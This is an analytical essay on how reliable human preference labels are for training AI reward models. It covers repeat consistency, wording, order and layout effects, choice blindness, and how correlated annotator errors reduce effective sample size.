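To find out whether a person has a stable view, researchers have to ask that person the same question again, because comparing different people's answers doesn't show this. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) analyzed surveys in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, their earlier answers predicted their later ones poorly. The 1958 answers also predicted the 1960 answers only about as well as the 1956 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been better predictors.

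Converse found that answers to one question, on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, fitted a model in which a minority had firm opinions that never changed and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Such random answers are called non-attitudes. Later survey research suggests that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that many stop doing so when offered a "don't know" option. Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, objected that vague questions could produce the same instability in the answers of people who did have opinions.

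The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a different explanation in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often have no ready-made ranking to report and build one while answering. His earlier experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein used pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. A preference constructed this way still reflects something the person cares about, but a different question might have brought out a different concern.

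Comparing two finished answers is more concrete than judging federal housing policy, so annotators might be more consistent than Converse's respondents. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on stored information about the participant. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it had been slight.

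These conditions should have favored stable answers. The questions were the participants' own, a language model had selected pairs that differed substantially, and three days is short enough for people to remember some of their choices. But participants could say that the answers were about the same, and moving from a slight preference to a tie apparently counted as a change, so not every change was necessarily a reversal. With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance, but the researchers took it seriously enough to use only strong preferences when they tested their reward model.

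A 68% repeat rate could also arise in different ways. If we ignore ties, Converse's model would produce it with firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and coin tosses on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. But so would people who leaned towards one answer in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the first case most of the labels are worthless, while in the second every label carries some information. We can't tell the two cases apart with only two answers per pair, but we could with several repeats, because the first model predicts that some pairs get the same answer every time.

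Ratings of other qualities may be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated 24 of the pairs again in reversed order. They repeated their exact rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The lowest of these rates, 67%, is close to the 68% in the memory study, but it suggests more consistency because two ratings are less likely to match by chance on a five-point scale than when there are only two answers. However, 24 repeats is a very small sample, and people may find similarity easier to judge than preference.

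### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two much larger datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, 1,500 participants chatted with language models, often on controversial subjects, and scored the answers from 1 to 100. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to an anonymous participant, so researchers can follow one person's scores.

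Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms had planned repeats, so the researchers searched for accidental ones. They used software to find pairs of prompts that were similar in meaning and had been rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they considered larger than ordinary variation in a person's scores. By this test, 19.9% of 683 PRISM pairs and 35.7% of 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

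An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, with the median participant inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs. The two figures apparently come from different sets of pairs. Even on the same pairs, a median across people can differ from a pooled rate, because people who contribute many pairs count more in the pooled rate.

| Data | Pairs | Pooled inconsistency rate | Median rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
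| PRISM, main analysis | 683 | 19.9% | not given |
| PRISM, appendix | 43,933 | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

Within the larger PRISM set, the median and the pooled rate nearly match. But this set probably consists largely of different answers to the same question. It includes more than 26,000 pairs with identical prompts, and PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to one prompt. If so, someone who scored GPT-4's answer about South Africa's president much higher than Flan-T5's would count as inconsistent for telling a good answer from a bad one. The inconsistency rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. This is a reason to doubt the measure, because inconsistency should fall as the items become more alike, though Ghafouri and colleagues treat it as a sign of robustness.

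The smaller set has a milder form of the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. Only 44 were true repeats, in which both responses also came from the same model. Calculating a test-retest rate would also require the number of true repeats that people scored less than 15 points apart, which the researchers don't give in their account of how they selected the cases.

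### Classifying the 44 cases

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause, based on the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether standards of judgment could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference on the matter. They classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts, and 1 (2%) as a real but unsettled preference. The measurement artifacts included a high score for a response that merely repeated the prompt.

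Besides the "Hello" exchange, the non-attitudes include a correct answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game), which one participant scored both 89 and 15. In the one unsettled preference, the participant gave scores of 63 and 85 to a model's response that agreed with a user's statement about people who lead insurrections.

These shares describe only ratings that the researchers had selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show that 57% of labels in PRISM or elsewhere are non-attitudes. One person can also contribute several cases, since the three scores for "Hello" make three pairs. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers treated all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes on the grounds that they could not imagine a preference about them. They acknowledge that others might classify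 borderline cases differently, and that two scores alone cannot show whether someone has no preference or a very unstable one.

### Similar requests with different wording

PluriHarms participants never rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings. Their 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and decided which request was more harmful in each of the other four.

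On the equivalent pairs, 70.8% of ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. On the other four pairs, 7.9% of ratings went the wrong way by more than 15 points. If only these large gaps and reversals count as inconsistent, the total is 78 of 673, or 11.6%. The simple 15-point rule, which also counted people who rightly gave different scores to different requests, gave 35.7% on the same data.

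The most striking pair of requests concerned a nuclear reactor. One asked how to override the boron controls and ignore alarms, and the other asked how to maximize power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One participant scored the first 100 and the second 0, and nearly a quarter scored the two more than 30 points apart. The wording may have swayed people, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe. But the average scores also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, so some participants may have seen a real difference between sabotage and a reckless attempt to produce more electricity.

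A pair about security research is harder to explain that way. Both requests asked how to reverse-engineer an app, one on behalf of a security researcher and the other from a student of security testing. The average scores were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of participants scored the two more than 30 points apart. The gaps went in both directions and canceled out, which looks more like individual instability than a shared reaction to one of the requests. Only 5% of participants had such a large gap on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

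Inattention could explain some of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the rest rated clear cases sensibly. They add that inattention should have affected all kinds of content, while the gaps were concentrated in certain pairs. This makes general carelessness unlikely, but people who pass a check can still misread a difficult request, and they would do so more often with technical requests about reactors and software than with a question about where an executive went to college.

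### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency affects the combined labels. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the person's scores varied across random sets of the same number of requests. A ratio well below 1 means the person scored consistently. The average ratio was below 1, which they take as evidence that most people's ratings had some structure.

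People with below-median ratios, who were more consistent, rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than people with above-median ratios. The correlation between a person's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Because less consistent annotators were also more lenient, Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is not neutral noise. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

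This measure is a poor test of whether someone would give the same answer twice, because requests within a theme can differ greatly in severity. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. Suppose one person scores five requests about self-harm 95, 100, 98, 100 and 97, and another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The first person will look harsher and more consistent, unless their scores on other themes offset this. But the second may have read more carefully and distinguished a request for safety information from a request for instructions.

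Scores near 100 also have little room to vary. Dividing by a person's overall variation corrects for this if they give everything a high score, but not fully if they give nearly 100 to every request on an alarming theme and much lower scores elsewhere. The upper limit of the scale could therefore explain part of the correlation between harshness and consistency.

The study's best-known result is that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, but this figure appears to combine the effects of two opposite filters. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent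 half. Only the sum of the two is close to 18.6%.

Some labels were bound to change, because the more consistent half of the annotators gives higher scores on average and PluriHarms contains many borderline requests, whose verdicts a small shift in scores can reverse. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many changes come from inconsistency and how many from using a different group of people. The changed labels are not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has shown whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way improves a reward model.

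The researchers also respond to the objection that their categories rest on assumptions. They say they need to assume only that *some* labels do not reflect preferences, while standard practice assumes that all labels do. Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the errors. They reply that such models would have to represent systematic effects, such as sensitivity to wording, as well as random noise. The most obvious objection is that models trained on these labels work well. The researchers suggest that the errors may do little harm in ordinary use, that models may learn the real patterns despite them, or that the human ratings used to evaluate the models may share the same faults. They have not tested these possibilities, and they accept that the overall share of labels without a real preference behind them is unknown.

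## Do order, wording and response format change the labels?

If annotators form some of their preferences while answering, the way a developer asks a question should affect their answers. Survey researchers have documented such effects for decades. People answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Researchers test for similar effects in labeling by giving comparable groups of people the same material and changing one feature of the task between groups. The largest of these experiments involve labels for single texts, while those in which people compare two AI responses are fewer and smaller.

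### Screen layout

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested five layouts for marking tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdwork site Prolific and randomly assigned each to one layout. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 tweets. The researchers collected three labels per layout for each of 3,000 tweets, many of them chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

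| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| All options on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

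Annotators used the hate-speech label a quarter more often when they first went through the whole batch looking only for hate speech than when they saw all the options on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators using it may have ticked one box and moved on, though they could tick two. Seeing the two categories side by side may also have led them to treat hate speech and offensive language as alternatives. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Kern and colleagues write that they should have added a sixth layout with the options reversed.

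When annotators went through the batch twice, they said yes less often to whichever question came second, which fits fatigue, since they were reading the same 50 tweets again. The order of the two questions about a single tweet mattered much less, changing the hate-speech rate by 1.4 points. Kern and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but by a simple calculation it is only about two standard errors, even if we treat every label as independent. An earlier study by four of the same researchers found a much larger gap, with 46.6% of tweets labeled as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

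The researchers then used BERT, an older language model, to train a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. They tested every classifier on labels from all five layouts combined. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. The classifier trained on single-screen labels was the worst at predicting offensive language, and its predictions differed most from the others'. However, classifiers did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts, which suggests that the layouts did not teach distinct standards. Layout clearly changed how often people used a label, but it had a modest effect on the trained models.

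### Position in a batch

An item's position in the sequence could also affect its label. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the same tweet data. Annotators were an estimated 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet in a batch as hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and label. Beck and colleagues call the effects small and think the most likely cause is fatigue or boredom. They add that annotators often label far more than 50 items, which could make the effects larger.

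Even these small effects are less certain than they look. The researchers shuffled each batch only once, so everyone who labeled a given tweet saw it at the same position. If the tweets near the end happened to be slightly milder, all 15 annotators would have marked them as hateful less often, which would look like an order effect. The published standard errors match what we get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. If labels on the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error would be more than twice as large, and the hate-speech result would no longer be statistically significant.

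An item can also affect the label of the next item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found this effect in several older datasets, though its direction varied. In one task, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Among reasonably accurate workers, answering "true" lowered the odds of answering "true" on the next item by about 16%, after allowing for the correct answers. In a task about which of two events happened first, the reduction was about 43%. The workers may have expected the answers to alternate, or each item may have looked different by contrast with the last.

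Workers who scored translations on a 100-point scale gave scores 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. The effect weakened as careful workers progressed through the batch, perhaps because they were settling on a scale. Mathur and colleagues found no such effect among good workers who rated the emotions in news headlines.

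None of these tasks involves choosing between responses, and some of the effects should not change such comparisons. If an annotator becomes more lenient over an afternoon, both responses in a pair benefit equally, so the choice stays the same. If the annotator instead rates the responses separately, one early and one late, the later one has an advantage. Fatigue could still affect comparisons, since a tired annotator may stop reading closely and choose by length. An annotator who has picked the left response four times in a row might also feel that the right one is due. These studies did not test either possibility.

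### Left or right

When labelers compare responses, the most obvious order effect is a habit of favoring the one on a particular side. Such a habit can be strong when people have no other basis for choosing. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

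The measured bias is much smaller for AI responses, which differ from each other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, with the rest tied. Most of this 5.1-point gap came from pairs in which one response was only slightly better, as we would expect if position matters most in close calls. But stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. The annotators' separate helpfulness ratings favored the second response by a similar margin, which seems to support that explanation. However, annotators saw both responses when they gave those ratings, so position could have affected the ratings too.

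Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and found that annotators preferred the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. The same annotators had also rated each response on its own, at a different time, and had given the first responses somewhat higher scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore attribute the gap to the quality of the responses rather than their order.

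In the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang and colleagues report an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so there was almost no overall lean. On coding questions, people favored the first response by an average of 0.13 points. With nearly 9,000 pairs, this difference is too large to be chance, but again it could reflect which models wrote the first responses. Randomizing positions removes this ambiguity. In the randomized data that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) examined, people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, although the language models that judged the same pairs favored the second response.

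Position could still affect individuals when the overall split is even, because people who favor the left could cancel out people who favor the right. To detect that, researchers have to show each pair in both orders. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with 750 pairs and 75 crowdworkers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They measured how often someone chose the same position both times and reported the higher of the two positions' rates, which was 20%. Random clicking would give about 25% for each position.

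The 20% could come from guessing rather than bias, because an annotator with no preference will sometimes pick the same side in both orders. Bias would make the rates for the two sides differ, but Koo and colleagues report only the higher rate for people. If the other rate was between 0% and 20%, people chose the same response in both orders for 60% to 80% of pairs.

Position may matter more in longer lists. In 2009 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began to show equally scored answers in random order instead of oldest first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random. The advantage of the top spot grew with the number of answers on the page. These answers were written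 by people, and users could skim or ignore them, whereas annotators are assigned a pair to compare. But the result is a reason for caution about tasks like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, in which contractors ranked four to nine responses at once.

### Ratings or comparisons

A preference label can come from comparing two responses directly or from rating each one separately. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for 500 pairs of responses. Annotators gave ratings from 1 to 7, and those making comparisons could call the responses equal. The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

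In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45% of pairs, while the two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2%. Ties are more common with ratings because two responses can both deserve a 5 on a coarse scale even if one is a little better. The reversals are harder to explain this way, and they made up roughly a third of the cases where both formats produced a winner.

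The mismatch between ratings and comparisons may not come from the format, because annotators also disagree when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. If we score ratings against comparisons by the same rule, they match 63.1% of the time. This check is rough because the two figures may rest on different numbers of votes per label, but it suggests that changing the format altered the result about as much as changing the annotator.

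Some annotators' explanations suggest that the response format affected their judgments. For one pair, annotators who compared the responses preferred the second because it was dense with information and the first seemed dull. Annotators who rated responses individually marked the second down for being too dense and for not following the instructions. Annotators may focus on how responses differ when they see them side by side, and on whether a response did what the user asked when they rate it alone.

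The format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by GPT-3.5. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model, then had people judge the picks against a fixed reference model's answers. When people made comparisons, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks 39.2%, and randomly chosen answers 33.9%. When people gave ratings instead, the two models' picks improved on random answers by almost the same amount, 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who trains and tests with the same format could therefore overestimate the improvement users would notice.

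Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a cleaner test, in which 33 annotators recruited through a graduate computer science course compared pairs of responses in one session and rated the same responses individually from 1 to 5 in another. They found no evidence that comparisons gave better data, although many developers prefer comparisons because they expect people to find them easier and to agree more. Agreement is only one aspect of quality, but the study measured how much annotators agreed on which response was better, and weighted kappa was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences derived from ratings.

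Annotators' comparisons matched the preferences implied by their own ratings 60% of the time and contradicted them 12% of the time; the rest involved ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and comparisons may measure related but different things. Some of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency, which the study didn't measure because nobody repeated the task in the same format. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their preferences even though the format stayed the same.

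The two formats also produced sharp disagreement on mostly different pairs, with an overlap of only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task's design than on the responses. But each pair had only two annotators, so a sharp disagreement may just mean that one of them misread something. Such mistakes would rarely affect the same pair in both formats, which could also explain the low overlap.

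Ratings and preferences agree much more closely when annotators give both in one sitting. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators rated two responses and then immediately compared them, the difference in ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. People probably try not to contradict a score they have just given, and the developers had also filtered out large disagreements. Still, when the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the combined label favored one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded differences that the five-point ratings missed.

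That extra detail did not clearly produce a better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same responses and tested them on RewardBench. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons scored 93.7, so the two formats may complement each other.

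### The question and the training

Developers can also influence what annotators take "better" to mean, through the question they ask and the training they give. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to do this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple driving game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal.

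Suppose one path collects a coin but leads away from the goal, while another collects nothing and heads straight for it. People could reasonably prefer the first because it has earned more points so far, or the second because it shows better decisions. RLHF algorithms usually treat people's preferences as judgments of the points earned within the clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether three interventions could get people to judge by points or by decisions: displaying the relevant score for each path, training people to calculate it, and changing the question. A control group saw no scores, had no special training and answered a neutral question.

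| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards judging by points | Shift towards judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then labeling the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then labeling a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

Displaying the score worked even though nobody told participants to use it. This shows how readily people rely on a number on the screen, but it isn't a practical method, because a developer who could calculate the right score would not need people's labels. Training also worked well within one game. When participants moved to a new game with a spaceship, however, those trained to judge by decisions were no closer to that standard than the control group. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired the trained participants.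 The control group also judged largely by decisions already, which left less room for change.

Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards judging by points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, one question was meant to make people consider both the points and where the vehicle ended up, but it moved them significantly towards judging by decisions instead. Developers therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the effect they intend.

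These results are weaker evidence than the significance tests suggest. The tests on training and wording compared individual labels, but each group had only nine or ten people who gave dozens of labels each, so one or two unusual participants could have had a large effect. Labels that fit the developer's formula better were also not always more useful. Participants trained to judge by points did so, but the reward functions the algorithm learned from their labels often led to poor driving.

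The experiment also differs from ordinary preference labeling because participants knew how many points everything was worth, so the researchers could say exactly what each standard implied. A conversation with a chatbot has no such scoring system, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the distinction between their standards mostly disappears when annotators judge a single answer. The result is also not strictly a framing effect, because questions about outcomes and decisions differ in substance. The similar requests in PluriHarms come closer to testing wording alone, although some of those also differed in meaning. For preference labels, the most we can infer is that people interpret a vague question in their own way, and that instructions can change the interpretation.

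### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the stability of preference labels after the choice by applying the choice blindness method to AI responses. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has switched the option they chose. The original study, by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, used photographs of faces, and participants detected only 13% of the switches at the time.

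Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. Participants read each pair side by side and selected the better response. On half of the trials, Wu then showed them one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, 200 in all, this was the response the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other response or indicate whether the displayed one had been A or B.

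Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by Wu's measure, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none. One participant, comparing answers to why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose a response that connected the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer *is* a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and repeated its statement about how bright the planet is.

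That example is not typical. Language models sorted the written reasons by which response they described, and Wu reports checking the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
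| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

People clearly defended the rejected response in about a fifth of the trials. In over a third, their reasons still fit their original choice, so they may have remembered it and barely looked at the page. Some participants probably noticed a swap without saying so, since nine who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed they had misclicked, or not thought it worth a complaint. The 91% is therefore the share of swaps that people did not report, and it probably overstates the share they failed to notice.

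Wu replies that this distinction doesn't matter for training, because an annotator who notices a swap and stays silent produces the same corrupted label. But the experiment didn't corrupt labels in this way. Participants chose before the swap, with both responses in view, and an ordinary labeling project would train on that choice. The later explanation shows that people remembered their choice poorly or didn't care enough to object, not that the choice was wrong or that they would have chosen differently if asked again.

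Someone can have a good reason for a choice and forget it a minute later, especially after reading many short texts by unfamiliar models. Swaps are also easy to miss when neither response is much better. That may have been common here, since the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu did not retest the choices themselves and lists this as future work. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but the human experiment does not estimate how many ordinary labels are reversed.

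The result suggests that if a software error attached a developer's requests for justifications to the wrong response, many annotators would write a plausible justification anyway. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label records what the annotator chose. Projects that keep both responses on the screen should have less of this problem, because annotators can see what they rejected.

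### What randomization cancels

Developers can reduce the effect of left-right bias by randomizing which side each response appears on. Suppose the left position adds 0.5 to a response's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. If two responses are equally good, the one on the left will win 62% of the time, but each will be on the left in half of the comparisons, so both will win 50% overall. If response A would win 75% of the time without the bias, it will win 83% when it is on the left and 65% when it is on the right, or about 74% on average. With randomization, the bias therefore only pulls the overall win rate slightly towards 50%. Position can still decide an individual label, so the data become a little noisier.

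Items should be shuffled separately for each annotator. If everyone sees the same random order, an item that follows a very bad one does so for everyone, and averaging more labels does not remove the effect. Mathur and colleagues point out that with separate orders, the effect becomes independent noise that averages out. Shuffling also spreads tired judgments evenly over the items, so fatigue puts no item at a disadvantage, but it doesn't make annotators less tired. If the decline that Beck and colleagues estimated is real, the overall rate of hate-speech labels in a batch of 50 tweets would still be about 1.4 points lower than if people judged every tweet as they judged the first.

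Randomizing positions and items does not remove the effects of layout, response format or question wording, because these are the same for every item and every annotator. A developer could vary them too, and Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts. This would show how much the results depend on the design, but averaging over the designs would not necessarily make the labels more accurate. The five layouts in the tweet experiment give an average hate-speech rate of 30%, and nobody knows whether that is more accurate than 26.8% or 33.5%. Likewise, if a developer asks half the annotators which answer is more helpful and the other half which is safer, the combined labels will not measure either helpfulness or safety.

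## Are the labels independent of one another?

Randomizing the order of responses and items works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Developers who collect several labels for each item rely on the same principle. It holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that for a given item, learning that one label is wrong does not change the chance that another is wrong. Independent annotators can still agree often, because they see the same two responses and one may be better. Annotators' errors are not independent when they share a cause, such as a habit of picking the longer response. On questions of taste, where no answer is correct, an error is a departure from whatever the developer wants to measure, such as the share of users who would prefer each response.

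In choice models, "independence" refers to the options rather than the people choosing. Models that cover more than two options often assume the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which adding near-copies of one response to the comparisons can change the reward scores of other responses. This can happen even if every annotator judges alone.

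The usual method of training a reward model assumes that labels are independent. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey of RLHF gives the training formula as a sum with one term for each label. If five annotators copy the same mistake, the mistake counts as five separate observations.

### The cost of shared errors

Suppose five annotators each pick the better response 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 84% of the time. Now suppose that on half of the items all five follow the same cue, such as a confident tone, which points to the better response 70% of the time. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time, but on those items five votes are no more accurate than one. The majority vote is right only 77% of the time overall, the average of 84% and 70%. Extra annotators help only on the other half of the items, so even an unlimited number could not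 raise the figure above 85%.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of labels. Suppose n labels each have variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

because each label contributes its own variance, each pair adds a shared part that depends on ρ, and averaging does not remove the shared part. The average of m independent labels has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

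effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between labels is 0.3, five labels provide as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and twenty provide as much as 3.0. As the number of labels grows, the equivalent number of independent labels approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so in this case it never exceeds about 3.3.

The formula also applies when one person labels many items. In an invented dataset, 40 people give 1,250 labels each, for a total of 50,000. Different people's labels are uncorrelated, but two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.02, perhaps because some people like long answers slightly more than others do. The term 1 + (n − 1)ρ is then about 26, so the 50,000 labels carry about as much information on an average tendency as 1,900 independent ones. An estimate of how often people prefer the longer answer would have a margin of error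 of about 2.2 percentage points, instead of the 0.4 expected from 50,000 independent labels. More labels from the same 40 people would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent labels can never exceed 2,000. If the 50,000 labels came from 400 people instead, they would be equivalent to about 14,400 independent ones.

This loss affects estimates of what people in general prefer. It matters less for comparisons between items that the same people judged, because a personal habit that affects both items equally cancels out.

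The number of people in the example is realistic, since teams of this size or smaller produced most of the labels for InstructGPT and for Anthropic's 2022 data. The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption, and developers rarely report the real figure. Researchers in neighboring fields do correct for such correlation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planned an experiment on reading data from tables, and estimated from earlier annotations that they needed 25% more people than a calculation assuming independence would suggest.

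### Seeing other people's answers

Annotators can also lose their independence by seeing one another's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They estimated each quantity five times and earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or, in the control condition, nothing about the others.

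Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average, which the researchers calculated on a logarithmic scale because some guesses were enormous. Yet the students became more confident. The true value was also further from the middle of the group's estimates, so someone relying on the range of answers would have been more easily misled.

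A mathematical identity explains how a group can converge without becoming more accurate. If we measure errors as squared distances from the truth, then

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

where diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, with a squared error of 100. If they talk and settle on 85 and 95, the average individual error falls from 1,000 to 125, but diversity falls from 900 to 25 and the average is still 90. Each person now looks much more accurate, although the pair together knows no more than before. A developer who checked annotators one at a time would see an improvement that disappears when their labels are combined.

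Later research disputed the idea that influence generally leaves groups no wiser. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cited earlier findings that people's estimates improve when they receive statistics or arguments from others. Becker, Brackbill and Centola then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) and again in Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018). In it, 1,360 people, mostly in networks of 40, estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. After each of the first two rounds, they saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to.

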